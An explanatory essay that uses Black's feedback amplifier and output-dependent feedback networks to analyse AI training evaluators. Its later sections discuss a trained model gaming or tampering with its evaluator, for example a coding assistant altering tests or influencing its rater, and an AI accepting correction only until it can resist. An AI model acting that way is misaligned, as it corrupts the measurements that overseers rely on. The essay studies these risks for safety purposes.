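# Feedback the Controlled System Cannot Touch, and Feedback It Can: From Black's Amplifier to AI Evaluators

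## How can feedback make an unreliable system behave precisely?

Negative feedback returns part of a system's output to its input, where it opposes the error in that output. Thermostats, speed governors on steam engines and most electronic amplifiers work this way. Control engineers call the system under control the plant. Even if the plant drifts with temperature, ages and responds unevenly, feedback can hold the output to within a small fraction of a percent of the intended value. But the part that measures the output and returns it must itself be accurate. People who train AI systems also rely on feedback, in the form of ratings, scores and test results, but this requirement is easiest to see in an amplifier, where a few lines of algebra are enough to derive it exactly.

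*Negative Feedback, Amplifiers, Governors, and More* (Guarnieri, 2017) traces negative feedback to a water clock that the Greek engineer Ctesibius built in the third century BCE, and counts James Watt's steam-engine governor of 1788 as its first industrial use. Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, applied it to the electronic amplifier in 1927.

### Black's problem with repeaters

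A telephone signal weakens as it travels along a wire, so telephone companies placed amplifiers, called repeaters, at intervals along long lines to restore it. In the 1920s these repeaters used vacuum tubes, which transistors later replaced. A tube's gain, the factor by which it multiplies its input, varied with the supply voltage, the temperature and the tube's age, as Kline explained in *Harold Black and the Negative-Feedback Amplifier* (1993). The output also wasn't exactly proportional to the input, so a pure tone came out with faint extra tones at other frequencies, a form of distortion.

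A telephone company could tolerate these faults when a wire carried one conversation through a handful of repeaters, but Black had a larger system in mind. Bell was moving to carrier telephony, in which several conversations share a wire, each in its own frequency band. The extra tones from one conversation can then land in another's band. In a 1977 interview, ETHW's *Oral-History:Harold S. Black*, Black recalled that the most troublesome distortion came through in the neighbouring channel as understandable speech, and that it grew in direct proportion to the number of amplifiers in the chain.

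Errors in gain accumulated as well. Engineers measure gain and loss in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which each 20 dB is a factor of ten in voltage, or a hundred in power, so the gains of amplifiers in a chain add. Guarnieri describes a test in early 1930 on a system that simulated a 12,000 km connection, where the repeaters had to offset a loss of about 12,000 dB. If their total gain had been off by 0.1%, the signal would have arrived about 12 dB too strong or too weak, a factor of sixteen in power.

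Black first worked with Mervin Kelly, who ran Bell's tube research, to get better tubes, but without success. He then accepted the distortion and looked for a way to remove it afterwards. His feedforward amplifier scaled the output down to the size of the input and subtracted one from the other, leaving only the distortion. A separate amplifier enlarged this remainder, and the circuit used it to cancel the distortion in the main output. Black applied for a patent in February 1925. According to Kline, the scheme depended on precise balances and subtractions, which were hard to achieve and harder to maintain in a working system. The separate amplifier also used vacuum tubes, so it had the same kinds of fault as the main one.

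On 2 August 1927, while taking the ferry across the Hudson to his laboratory, Black had the idea that worked. He wrote it down on a blank page of that morning's *New York Times*. *Stabilized Feedback Amplifiers* (Black, 1934) describes how to build an amplifier with far more gain than the job needs, say 40 dB more, and then return part of the output to the input to remove the excess. Black noted in *Feedback Amplifiers* (1934), a plainer account for Bell's house magazine, that engineers had ordinarily seen no advantage in feedback that would justify the loss of amplification. He filed for a patent in 1928, but the US patent office did not grant it until December 1937.

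### The gain with feedback

Let A be the open-loop gain, which is how much the amplifier multiplies its input when there is no feedback. The feedback network is the part that returns a fraction of the output to the input for comparison, and the feedback fraction β is the share that it returns. If the input voltage is x and the output voltage is y, the network returns βy. The amplifier then acts on the difference between the two, x − βy, so that

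y = A(x − βy).

Collecting the terms in y gives y(1 + Aβ) = Ax. The gain of the whole arrangement, which engineers call the closed-loop gain G, is therefore

G = y/x = A/(1 + Aβ).

Black wrote μ for the amplifier's gain. He added the returned voltage to the input instead of subtracting it, and let the circuit reverse its sign, so his papers give the gain with feedback as μ/(1 − μβ).

The product Aβ is the loop gain, the factor by which one trip around the loop multiplies a signal. When the loop gain is large, the 1 in the denominator is negligible, A cancels, and G is close to 1/β. An amplifier whose feedback network returns a hundredth of the output has a gain of about a hundred, almost regardless of the condition of its tubes.

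Suppose the amplifier's gain A is 100,000, the feedback network returns a fraction β = 0.01 of the output, and the input is 10 millivolts. The output settles at 0.999 volts. The network returns 9.99 millivolts, which leaves a difference of about 0.01 millivolts at the amplifier's input, and the amplifier multiplies that difference by 100,000 to produce the 0.999 volts. If the tubes age and A falls to 50,000, the output starts to drop, so the returned voltage drops too and the difference grows. The difference has to double to make up for the lost gain, but because it was only a thousandth of the input to begin with, the output falls by only about a thousandth of its value.

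Feedback would not make the gain steadier if 1/β were as unsteady as A. Usually 1/β is much steadier, because the feedback network only has to reduce a voltage, and passive parts, which add no energy to the signal, can do that. For example, when a 99,000-ohm resistor and a 1,000-ohm resistor are connected in series, the voltage across the smaller one is a hundredth of the total. Resistors have no supply voltage to drift and no tube to wear out. *Properties and Modeling of Feedback Systems*, a chapter of an MIT textbook, bases the case for feedback on this difference between components. Stable passive parts with precisely known values are easy to buy, whereas the characteristics of active elements vary with age and operating conditions.

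### Errors in the amplifier and errors in the network

How much does an error in each part matter? Taking logarithms of the formula gives ln G = ln A − ln(1 + Aβ). Letting A change by a small amount dA while β stays fixed, and then β by dβ while A stays fixed, gives two results:

dG/G = [1/(1 + Aβ)] × dA/A

dG/G = −[Aβ/(1 + Aβ)] × dβ/β

Feedback reduces the effect of a relative error in A on the output by a factor of 1 + Aβ. A relative error in β reaches the output almost undiminished, because its multiplier, Aβ/(1 + Aβ), is just under one. It also has a minus sign, because returning more of the output lowers the gain. Ignoring the sign, the two multipliers add up to exactly one. Feedback shifts the output's dependence from the amplifier to the feedback network, and a higher loop gain shifts more of it. Black derived both results in his own notation and remarked that feedback leaves stability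 with respect to β "neither appreciably improved nor degraded".

With numbers, the difference is stark:

| Open-loop gain A | G when β = 0.0100 | G when β = 0.0101 | Effect of the 1% error in β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 99.80 | 98.81 | −0.988% |
| 100,000 | 99.90 | 98.91 | −0.989% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99 | 99.00 | −0.990% |

When A = 100,000 and β = 0.01, G is 99.90. Halving A lowers G by 0.1%. (The formula for small changes would give half that figure because it divides by 1 + Aβ at the original gain, which is 1,001, instead of at the halved gain, which is 501.) Raising β by 1% lowers G by 0.99%. So a 1% error in the feedback network changes G about ten times as much as a 50% error in the amplifier.

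More gain does not correct an error in β. An amplifier with ten times the gain brings G closer to 1/β, which is the wrong target if β is wrong, and the 1% error in β shifts G slightly more than before. The loop brings the output to the value at which the returned voltage nearly matches the input, and it has no second measurement of the output that could reveal an error in the first. The MIT chapter concludes that a designer who wants the benefits of feedback has to measure the output accurately.

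Engineers also make use of this dependence. A telephone cable weakens some frequencies more than others, and building a circuit with exactly the opposite behaviour is often difficult. Black instead put a network that imitated the cable's losses into the feedback path. At frequencies where the network returned less of the signal, the amplifier's gain rose by nearly the same proportion, so its overall response became the inverse of the cable's. *Properties and Modeling of Feedback Systems* gives a nonlinear example, in which a transistor or diode with an exponential response, placed in the feedback path, turns an ordinary amplifier into a logarithmic one. The designer chooses these network characteristics deliberately, but accidental ones would affect the output just as much.

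### Distortion, and where it enters

Feedback reduces distortion by the same arithmetic, because a nonlinear amplifier is one whose gain changes with the size of the signal. The MIT chapter gives an example with a deliberately bad output stage. An amplifier with a gain of 1,000 drives a stage that gives no output until its own input reaches 1 volt. Between 1 and 3 volts the stage passes changes at full strength, between 3 and 8 volts it passes them at a tenth of full strength, and beyond 8 volts it saturates and its output stays flat. The feedback network returns a tenth of the output to the amplifier's input.

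The closed-loop gain for small changes is 9.9 where the stage responds at full strength and 9.1 where it has lost nine-tenths of its response, a fall of only 8%. The dead zone extends a volt on either side of zero at the stage itself, but only a thousandth of a volt at the input of the whole circuit. As with the ageing tubes, the difference between input and returned voltage grows to compensate wherever the stage responds weakly, so the signal entering the stage carries a distortion roughly opposite to the stage's own. Feedback does not help with saturation, because the loop gain for small changes is zero once the output can no longer change.

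The benefit also depends on where in the circuit an unwanted signal arises. The chapter shows that a disturbance at the output stage, such as hum from a cheap power supply, shrinks relative to the signal by the amount of gain that comes before it. Noise that enters at the input does not shrink, because the loop amplifies it along with the signal. Black added that if the feedback circuit itself produces distortion, the amount at the output is usually about μβ/(1 − μβ) times what that circuit would generate alone. With a loop gain of 1,000, that is 99.9% of it, whereas the amplifier's own distortion falls to about a thousandth.

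Designers cannot raise the loop gain without limit, because signals take time to travel around the loop. A late correction can overshoot, leaving a larger error than the one it was meant to remove and making the circuit oscillate. Telephone engineers called this singing, and in 1932 Harry Nyquist of AT&T published a criterion for predicting whether a given amplifier would sing.

### What Black measured

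The figures in Black's 1934 paper agree with the theory. He reported that when the plate voltage, the main supply to the tubes, went from 240 to 260 volts, the gain of his feedback amplifiers varied by less than 0.01 dB, compared with about 0.7 dB for a conventional amplifier of comparable size. At full load, distortion products were 75 dB below the signal, compared with 35 dB for the conventional design. According to the formula, giving up 40 dB of gain should divide the amplifier's errors by about a hundred, which would reduce the gain variation from 0.7 dB to 0.007 dB and lower the distortion by 40 dB.

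Running the amplifiers in a chain was a harder test because their drifts could add up. Bell ran 70 of them in tandem at Morristown, New Jersey, in a field trial of carrier telephony over cable. If 70 conventional amplifiers each drifted by 0.7 dB in the same direction, the total drift would be 49 dB, which changes the power by a factor of about 80,000. If each amplifier stays within 0.01 dB, the total drift is at most 0.7 dB, which changes the power by less than a fifth. According to Black's magazine account, the gain of each Morristown amplifier changed by no more than 0.0007 dB per volt of supply, and by only 0.00005 dB per volt at 20 kilohertz. At full load, the distortion from each amplifier had at most a ten-millionth of the signal's energy.

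Some of these figures are better than loop gain alone can explain. Between 20 and 25 kilohertz, feedback made the gain more than a thousand times steadier while lowering it by less than 35 dB, a factor of about 56. This was possible because A and β describe shifts in a wave's timing as well as changes in its size. At certain combinations of the two, a small change in the size of A leaves the size of G unchanged, and Black noted that near 23 kilohertz the stability "must be perfect" for this reason. The largest change he recorded in the working band, 0.0007 dB per volt, is a fairer guide to what feedback generally achieves. It is about a fiftieth of the drift in his conventional amplifier, much as the simple formula suggests.

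The inventor made these measurements of his own invention, and his employer published them. But Bell also backed them with money by later manufacturing a cable system that, according to *A Carrier Telephone System for Toll Cables*, grew out of the Morristown experiments.

### Some terms from machine learning

Developers of AI systems also correct an unreliable component with feedback on its output, but they have their own names for the parts. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. An automatic procedure called training changes these values little by little until the outputs improve by some measure. A language model is a model that produces text. An agent is a model, together with the software around it, that takes actions as well as answering. For example, it might run a command on a computer, use the result to choose the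 next command, and continue in this way for many steps.

A language model first learns from a huge collection of text, which makes it good at continuing a passage but not especially good at doing what a user asks. Developers usually follow this with supervised fine-tuning. They collect examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions with good answers, and adjust the model's parameters until its own answers resemble them. When the examples are instructions with suitable responses, developers also call this instruction tuning.

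Reinforcement learning does not use model answers. The system produces an attempt, the attempt gets a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A programmer can write the reward rule for chess in a line or two, but it is much harder to write a rule that gives helpful explanations high scores and misleading ones low scores.

The common way around this is a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which outputs people prefer. Human raters look at two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Training then adjusts the reward model so that its scores fit their choices. The standard assumption, which goes by the name of the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices through a formula. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

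1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

If two answers have equal scores, a rater should be equally likely to prefer either one. If the first answer leads by one point, a rater should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned models of preference. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) says that developers usually start with instruction tuning, then train a reward model, and then run reinforcement learning with the reward model's scores as the reward. In that last stage, they commonly add a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its starting behaviour. Human raters do not read the answers that the model produces at this stage, and the reward model's score replaces their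 judgment.

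## What happens when an amplifier's output changes its own feedback network?

In the formula for the gain with feedback, β is a fixed number. Two resistors can hold β nearly fixed, but the amplifier's output drives current through both of them. That current can change the amplifier's gain and the resistors' temperature, and the change in temperature can change β. Laumeister (2013), in *Passive Components Aren't Really So Passive (Part 2)*, points out that even passive parts such as resistors alter signals in ways that depend on temperature, voltage and frequency.

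### Loading

Loading is the small, calculable change in a circuit that results from connecting another circuit to it. A feedback network loads the amplifier at both its output and its input. If the amplifier in the earlier example has an output resistance of 1,000 ohms, this acts like a resistor in series with the output, and the current drawn by the 99,000-ohm and 1,000-ohm feedback resistors lowers the output voltage by about 1%. The network also adds the equivalent of 990 ohms in series with the amplifier's input. If the input resistance is 100,000 ohms, this reduces the voltage reaching the amplifier by about another 1%. Together, these losses lower the open-loop gain A from 100,000 to about 98,000, but the gain with feedback, G, drops by only 0.002%.

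Lecture slides from ShanghaiTech University (2026) account for loading with two fixed resistances, one at each end of the amplifier. The designer includes them when calculating A, then uses the ordinary formula with the same β. *Understanding Loading In Feedback Amplifier Analysis* (Toledo-Quinones, 2003) starts from an ideal diagram in which the amplifier and the feedback network are separate blocks. The two added resistances let a designer keep using that diagram once the blocks are connected. Loading does little harm because it affects A, where feedback suppresses errors, and because it is the same for loud and quiet signals, so a designer can calculate it once, before building anything.

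Equipment outside the amplifier can load it too, and an engineer may not know what a customer will connect. Black therefore placed balanced bridges at the input and output. A bridge is a ring of four components, or arms. It is balanced when their values are in the right ratio, so that a voltage between one pair of opposite corners produces none between the other pair. These bridges kept the feedback from depending on the circuits attached to the amplifier.

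### Self-heating

Heat is harder to deal with because it depends on the signal. A resistor turns electrical power into heat, and its resistance changes with temperature. Manufacturers quote this change in parts per million per degree Celsius (ppm/°C). Laumeister reports that distributors list thousands of resistors with a 1% tolerance, typically with a temperature coefficient of ±100 ppm/°C, or ±0.01% per degree. Analog Devices' handbook chapter *Hardware and Housekeeping Techniques* gives a quarter-watt resistor a thermal resistance of 125°C per watt, so each hundredth of a watt warms it by 1.25°C.

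Suppose a network of 990 ohms and 10 ohms returns a hundredth of the output. When the output is 16 volts, the larger resistor dissipates about 0.25 watts, which is its full rating. It warms by 31°C, and at +100 ppm/°C its resistance rises by 0.31%. The smaller resistor dissipates about a hundredth of that power and hardly warms at all. β therefore falls by about 0.31%, and G rises by about the same proportion. This one warm resistor can cause three times as much error as halving A, which changed G by 0.1%. Raising the loop gain would not reduce the error, because the error is in β.

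Analog Devices advises designers to run critical resistors well below their rated power, and its handbook gives a milder example, with resistors of 9,900 and 100 ohms, each with a temperature coefficient of 25 ppm/°C, and an output of about 10 volts. The larger resistor dissipates 9.9 milliwatts and warms by 1.24°C, which changes the gain by 31 ppm. That is half the smallest step that a 14-bit converter, which turns voltages into numbers, can distinguish. At half the voltage, the power falls to a quarter, so the error should be about 8 ppm. (The handbook gives 15 ppm, which would be correct for half the power.) In either case, if a designer trims the resistors to give the right gain at full output, the gain will be slightly wrong at every other level.

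If the temperature can follow the signal within a cycle, self-heating also distorts the waveform. The heating depends on the square of the voltage, so it peaks twice in each cycle, which produces an extra tone at three times the signal's frequency. In *OPA1612 distortion*, a thread on a Texas Instruments support forum, Paul reported such a tone from an amplifier with a gain of ten. It was 100 dB below the signal when the output swung through 20 volts, and 96 dB below when it swung through 25. He blamed heating in the feedback resistors, and physically smaller resistors did make the distortion worse. But halving both resistances reduced it, which is odd because a lower resistance takes more power at the same voltage. Heat may not have been the only cause, since his resistors were thick-film and, according to Laumeister, a higher voltage opens new conducting paths in high-voltage thick-film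 resistors and lowers their resistance directly.

Heat from the output causes much less error if it affects both resistors equally. β is the smaller resistance divided by the sum of the two, so it stays the same if both rise by the same percentage. Texas Instruments' *RES11A* datasheet (2023) describes resistors that share one piece of silicon and therefore warm together, which largely preserves their ratio. Analog Devices mentions matched pairs whose temperature coefficients agree to within 2 to 10 ppm/°C. If both resistors in such a pair warmed by 31°C, β would change by at most 0.03%, a tenth of the error in the 16-volt example.

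### Hewlett's lamp

William Hewlett designed a circuit that depends on self-heating. According to HPE's *Resistance-Capacity Oscillator*, he built the prototype in 1938 as a graduate student at Stanford, and it led to the Model 200A, Hewlett-Packard's first product. An oscillator is an amplifier that supplies its own input, so it produces a steady tone without an external signal. Hewlett's has two return paths. One is a network of resistors and capacitors that feeds the output back to reinforce the signal. At one frequency, this network returns a third of the output, so a gain of exactly three keeps the tone going. APS's *Wien Bridge Oscillator Junior Lab*, a teaching experiment, derives this condition.

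No fixed pair of resistors can hold the gain at exactly three. If the gain is slightly lower, the tone dies away, and if it is slightly higher, the tone grows until the tubes overload and distort it.

The other return path is an ordinary negative-feedback network, which sets the gain. Hewlett used a small incandescent lamp for the resistor that supplies the returned voltage. Terman, Buss and colleagues, including Hewlett, describe how the lamp controls the gain in *Some Applications of Negative Feedback with Particular Reference to Laboratory Equipment*. The filament runs at a temperature where its resistance changes rapidly with current. If the tone grows, more current heats the filament and raises its resistance, so the network returns a larger share of the output and the gain falls. If the tone weakens, the filament cools and the gain rises. The gain is three when the lamp has half the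 resistance of the resistor it is paired with, so the tone settles at the strength that heats the lamp to that resistance.

Terman and colleagues reported that, with the lamp, the output stayed constant to within about 10% from 20 to 20,000 cycles per second, with distortion of only about 0.25%. A tube that overloads would also stop the tone from growing, but it would flatten the peaks of the wave. In his patent, *Variable Frequency Oscillation Generator*, Hewlett (1942) explained that the lamp responds too slowly to do this and averages over the peaks instead. In *The Bridge-Stabilized Oscillator*, L. A. Meacham (1938) of Bell Telephone Laboratories similarly used a thermally controlled arm to keep a bridge in balance, and held short-term frequency variations to two parts in a hundred million.

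If Hewlett had put the lamp in the other position in the network, a stronger tone would have reduced the feedback and raised the gain, so the tone would have grown until the tubes overloaded. Oliver (1960) pointed out in *The Effect of μ-Circuit Non-Linearity on the Amplitude Stability of RC Oscillators* that a component whose resistance falls as it warms would work in that position. The output changes β in both Hewlett's circuit and this one, and both are stable because a larger output increases the feedback.

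### When the reading depends on the output

The same reasoning applies to any loop that compares a measurement, or reading, with a target. In the amplifier, the returned voltage is the reading, and the input it should match is the target. *Feedback* (Roscoe, 2007), a set of MIT course notes, gives the rule of thumb that at very high gain the output takes whatever value makes the reading equal the target, so the output is correct only if the reading is correct.

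Suppose a designer wants the reading to be a hundredth of the output y, but a larger output weakens the network, so that the reading is actually

r(y) = 0.01·y·(1 − 0.001y).

This formula is invented, and its effect is much stronger than that of heat on a good resistor. For a target of 1, the output should be 100, but the reading at that output is only 0.9, so the loop raises the output further. Setting r(y) = 1 gives y² − 1000y + 100,000 = 0, and the smaller solution is y = 112.7. At that point, the network returns an 11.3% smaller share of the output, and the output is 12.7% too high.

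More gain makes this slightly worse, as it does with a fixed error in β. The output is 112.41 with an open-loop gain of 50,000, 112.56 with 100,000 and 112.69 with a million.

The quadratic equation has a second solution, and both change with the target:

| Target | Intended output | Lower solution | Error at lower solution | Upper solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 10.1 | 1% | 989.9 |
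| 0.5 | 50 | 52.8 | 6% | 947.2 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 112.7 | 13% | 887.3 |
| 2.0 | 200 | 276.4 | 38% | 723.6 |
| 2.4 | 240 | 400.0 | 67% | 600.0 |
| 2.5 | 250 | 500.0 | 100% | 500.0 |

The error is modest for small targets, so someone who tested the circuit only at low levels might think the network was sound. The error grows quickly as the target rises. Raising the target from 2.4 to 2.5 should add 10 to the output, but it adds 100.

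The reading matches the target of 1 at both solutions, but only the lower one, 112.7, is a stable equilibrium. If a disturbance raises the output slightly above 112.7, the reading rises above 1 and the amplifier lowers the output again. At 887.3, a small increase in the output *lowers* the reading. The amplifier responds by raising the output, which lowers the reading further, and the output climbs until it reaches the power supply's limit. After a small decrease from 887.3, the output falls until it settles at 112.7. The loop can therefore recover only from outputs below 887.3.

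The algebra gives the same answer. Let x be the target, and suppose that the output approaches A(x − r(y)) with a time constant τ, so that

τ·dy/dt = A(x − r(y)) − y.

Let r′(y) be the slope of the reading. A small deviation from equilibrium shrinks if 1 + A·r′(y) is positive and grows if it is negative. When A is very large, only the sign of the slope matters. Here the slope is 0.01·(1 − 0.002y), which is positive below y = 500 and negative above it.

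The reading peaks at 2.5, when y = 500. If the target is 3, no output produces a matching reading. The amplifier raises the output to 500, where the reading is still 0.5 short, and keeps raising it. Past 500 the reading falls and the shortfall grows, so the output rises until it reaches the limit of the supply.

Laumeister remarks that a feedback loop is unaffected by small nonlinear errors as long as it corrects in the right direction. That is true of errors in the parts that the loop corrects. But at 112.7 the loop also corrects in the right direction, and the output is still wrong.

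If the effect is reversed, so that a larger output strengthens the network, the reading becomes 0.01·y·(1 + 0.001y). For a target of 1, the output is then 91.6. For positive outputs, the reading now always rises with the output, so it has no peak, and every positive target has one stable output within the range of the supply. Hewlett's lamp acts in this direction. The loop always settles, but at 91.6 it is 8% below the intended value.

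### Feedback with memory

So far the reading has depended only on the present output. Some resistors behave nearly this way. The resistance of carbon-composition resistors, an old type, changes with the applied voltage and returns to its earlier value when the voltage does. Laumeister describes an audio circuit in which the gain-setting resistor has a lower resistance at the top of each wave than at the bottom, which adds a tone at twice the signal's frequency.

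A warm resistor is different, because its temperature depends on what the output has been doing for some time. To add this to the example, replace the second y in the formula with w, a running average of recent output that gives most weight to the latest values:

reading = 0.01·y·(1 − 0.001w).

When the circuit is switched on cold with a target of 1, w is zero and the output is 100, as the designer intended. As the network warms, the output rises to about 107 after one time constant and eventually settles at 112.7. Suppose the target is then raised to 2 until the output settles at 276.4. When the target returns to 1, the output is 138.2 because the network is still hot, and it gradually falls back to 112.7. The same target can therefore give different outputs, depending on how hot the network is. With a target of 3, the output starts at the intended 300, so a brief test would find nothing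 wrong, but the output then climbs without settling.

An engineer can measure a memoryless network by trying each output level once, but measuring one with memory also requires controlling what came before each measurement. Human raters whose standards shift as they read a system's answers would also be feedback with memory.

Memory can also upset a loop whose influence is in the stabilising direction, because the correction arrives late. In Hewlett's oscillator, a change in the lamp's resistance alters how fast the tone grows or shrinks, so the tone's strength changes gradually. The lamp's slow response adds to the delay. Bode, in *Relations Between Attenuation and Phase in Feedback Amplifier Design*, related such delays to the rate at which loop gain falls as frequency rises. In the circuits he considered, a steady fall of 12 dB for each doubling of frequency goes with a phase shift of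 half a cycle, which is enough to turn a correction into a reinforcement.

Oliver found that the lamp and the accumulation together give a long stretch of this 12 dB slope. In his example, the tone is 500,000 cycles per second and the lamp's time constant is about 0.8 seconds. If the amplifier were perfectly linear, a disturbance would make the strength of the tone swing up and down 224 times a second. The swings would take about 1.6 seconds, or some 350 cycles, to shrink to roughly a third of their original size.

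Most real oscillators behaved far better, and Oliver traced the difference to a small imperfection in the amplifier. Its gain falls very slightly as the signal grows, and this compression acts immediately, unlike the lamp. With distortion 66 dB below the tone, or about one part in two thousand, disturbances died out normally. When he lowered the oscillation level until distortion was about 90 dB below the tone, the trouble appeared. Hewlett-Packard's production line had already occasionally turned out oscillators with extremely low distortion, and the strength of their tone invariably "bounced" after a disturbance. Skillen's master's thesis, *Transient Stability of the Wien Bridge Oscillator* (1964), likewise found that a linear analysis predicts a highly unstable response that most oscillators do not show. The lamp holds the level steady over the long run, but it does so smoothly only in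 combination with a faster effect such as the amplifier's compression.

### Influence without search

An amplifier's output can disturb its own feedback, but the amplifier does not search for outputs that do so. Current heats a feedback resistor whether the heat raises the reading, lowers it or leaves it unchanged. Even the runaway past the peak comes from a fixed rule that raises the output when the reading is below the target, whether or not the output is changing β. The amplifier has no mechanism for trying several outputs, comparing the resulting readings and repeating the outputs that altered the network favourably.

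## What corresponds to the feedback network when an AI system is trained?

The nearest counterpart to the feedback network is the evaluator, meaning whatever turns a system's behaviour into the score or verdict that corrects it. The evaluator can be a person, a reward model or a test program. Unlike the amplifier, a system in reinforcement learning tries many outputs and repeats the ones that scored well. If an attempt scored well because it altered the evaluator, training reinforces that too.

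Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to repair a program that calculates invoices. The assistant edits the code and explains its changes. A test suite runs the code on sample inputs, checks the results, and counts how many tests pass. The user reads the explanation and rates the work. The developer then trains the assistant on a score that combines the pass count and the rating.

| Part of the loop | Amplifier | Coding assistant |
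|---|---|---|
| Plant | Vacuum tubes | The model |
| Output | A voltage | Code, explanations and other actions |
| Sensor | Feedback resistors | Test logs and whatever the user reads |
| Comparison | Subtraction at the input | Pass count and the user's rating |
| Target | The input voltage | The program the user wanted |
| Correction | A changed signal entering the tubes | Changed parameters |

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) divides any control loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention, each of which can fail separately. For example, distortion or delay can spoil the sensing, and corrupted processing can spoil the decision. In the amplifier, different components do these jobs, but a human rater both senses and judges, so it can be hard to tell whether a bad rating came from poor information or poor judgment.

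Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, wrote training as a control loop in two equations. Let w be the list of the model's parameters, u the update that training applies, and ξ the random error that comes from calculating the update on a small sample of data. Then

w(next) = w − u + ξ.

Let y be a measure of behaviour, such as a score for toxic language. In the simplest case,

y = h·w + v,

where h is a list of weights that converts parameters into the score and v is measurement noise. The controller chooses u to keep y near a target. Perrier offers this as a toy model and assumes that h is known, which does the same work as assuming two good resistors. Repeated measurements average out the noise v, but they do not reveal an error in h. If h measures the wrong thing, the loop brings the wrong thing to the target.

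### Where the mapping is loose

The amplifier's feedback changes the signal entering the tubes but not the tubes themselves, so the old gain and distortion return if an engineer disconnects the network. Training changes the model itself, so the corrections and errors it introduces remain after the evaluator is removed. Replacing a bad feedback resistor corrects the amplifier's output almost at once, but a developer who fixes a bad test suite must also retrain the model that the old tests shaped.

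Some feedback changes only the model's next input, as when the coding assistant runs the tests, reads an error message and tries again. This is closer to Black's arrangement. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, count both this and training as feedback, and distinguish them by what they act on and how fast it changes, with training the slowest. They argue that training alone cannot guarantee good behaviour, because what counts as safe depends on the user, the task and the surroundings, and no training procedure can list all of these in advance. They also caution that today's models differ from the plants that classical control theory addressed. The models have billions or trillions of parameters, respond very nonlinearly and run several processes at different speeds.

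The two systems differ more in their targets. An amplifier's target is a voltage at its input terminals, so an engineer can measure it, measure the output with a separate meter and check that the output is a hundred times the input. The program a user wanted can't be measured directly. The tests hold correct answers for a few sample inputs, but otherwise the target exists only in the evaluator's judgment. A second evaluator can usefully disagree with the first, but it only adds another judgment. A score alone also doesn't show how to improve the program. The amplifier receives the size and sign of its error, whereas with a rating of six out of ten, training has to find improvements by trial.

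Finally, the evaluator has to take in the plant's output, and that output can change the evaluator. How easily this happens depends on the task. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in *REALab* that in most simulated games the reward reaches the learning system through a channel that no move in the game can affect, which makes it about as secure as a resistor in a sealed box. Influence is harder to prevent when the system's task requires access to things the evaluator relies on for its feedback. The coding assistant, for example, works in the file system where the tests are stored and has to talk to the person who will rate it.

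### Millidge's case for feedback control

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem* that feedback control makes this problem easier, even during recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems produce improved versions of themselves. He says much alignment theory assumes that developers must get a system's values exactly right before self-improvement begins and then hope the values survive. He compares this to sending a rocket to Mars by choosing the launch angle and never steering. Turbulence and small variations in thrust would make the rocket miss by millions of kilometres, however careful the calculation, so real spacecraft measure and correct their course along the way.

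Millidge says that feedback makes a system much less sensitive to where it starts, and that it needs only a rough model of the system it controls. Controllers are also often much simpler than what they control. A thermostat regulates a building's temperature without any model of how heat moves through it, and hunger and thirst regulate animals' complicated behaviour fairly well. Millidge finds this encouraging because people will probably have to use comparatively "dumb" systems to control far more capable ones.

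Black's amplifier shows how simple a controller can be, since two resistors govern a whole set of tubes. A thermostat's rule can also be simple, but only because a thermometer reduces the state of the room to one number, and the heater normally affects that number by warming the room. If someone puts the heater directly under the thermometer, the same rule leaves the room cold.

Millidge asks for sensors in the form of fast, regular tests that cover as many kinds of misalignment as possible. He also asks for reliable ways to adjust a model, a definition of the target, and pauses between rounds of self-improvement so that corrections do not arrive late. He notes that developers can in principle inspect everything inside a model, but that understanding what they find would probably take significant research advances.

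He also hopes that an AI that starts out well aligned will help its controller, or at least not optimise against it, as long as it stays reasonably aligned. This need not be circular, even though the controller is there to keep the AI aligned, because a loop can work well within a certain region and fail outside it. The invented circuit with the weakening feedback network recovered if its output was below 887.3 and ran away if it was above. Millidge thinks that some current models, such as Claude, may already be inside the safe region. We cannot use control theory to determine whether they are, because nobody has the equation needed to calculate the boundary.

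Several readers on the forum LessWrong agreed that feedback matters but doubted that this gets developers very far. One replied that developers have only a vague idea of the target and no reliable way to tell how close a model is to it. If they had a clear target and a reliable measure, they could train the model directly towards the target and would not need control theory. Otherwise they run into Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimise for it. The reader wrote that feedback control does not help with this because "controllers are only as good as the feedback you send them".

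The amplifier equations show how both sides can be right. The advantages Millidge describes apply to errors in A, which arise when the plant drifts or is poorly understood, and feedback divides those errors by 1 + Aβ. The reply concerns errors in β, which reach the output almost undiminished. The reader goes too far in saying that good measurement would make control theory unnecessary, since amplifiers with excellent feedback resistors still oscillated when corrections came late. But the hardest part of Millidge's programme is building the sensors, and in the rocket comparison those are assumed to exist already.

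Other readers questioned the comparison itself. One wrote that navigators know the physics of spaceflight, but nobody knows the "physics" of self-improvement. Another thought that Millidge had misread the pessimists, who worry mainly that the first AI will already have the wrong goals and will accept correction only while it is too weak to resist, and less that small errors will grow. In the invented circuit, such an AI would start above 887.3. A third suspected that self-improvement would come in jumps, which control theory handles badly because it often assumes smooth change.

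Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had earlier made a related comparison. Engineers could in principle program a car to drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles without sensors, but they would have to predict every other car and every patch of road. With sensors, they can sometimes prove that a vehicle will arrive safely even when forces of limited strength, such as wind, act against it. For an AI system, the feedback would be new information about what people want as their circumstances change.

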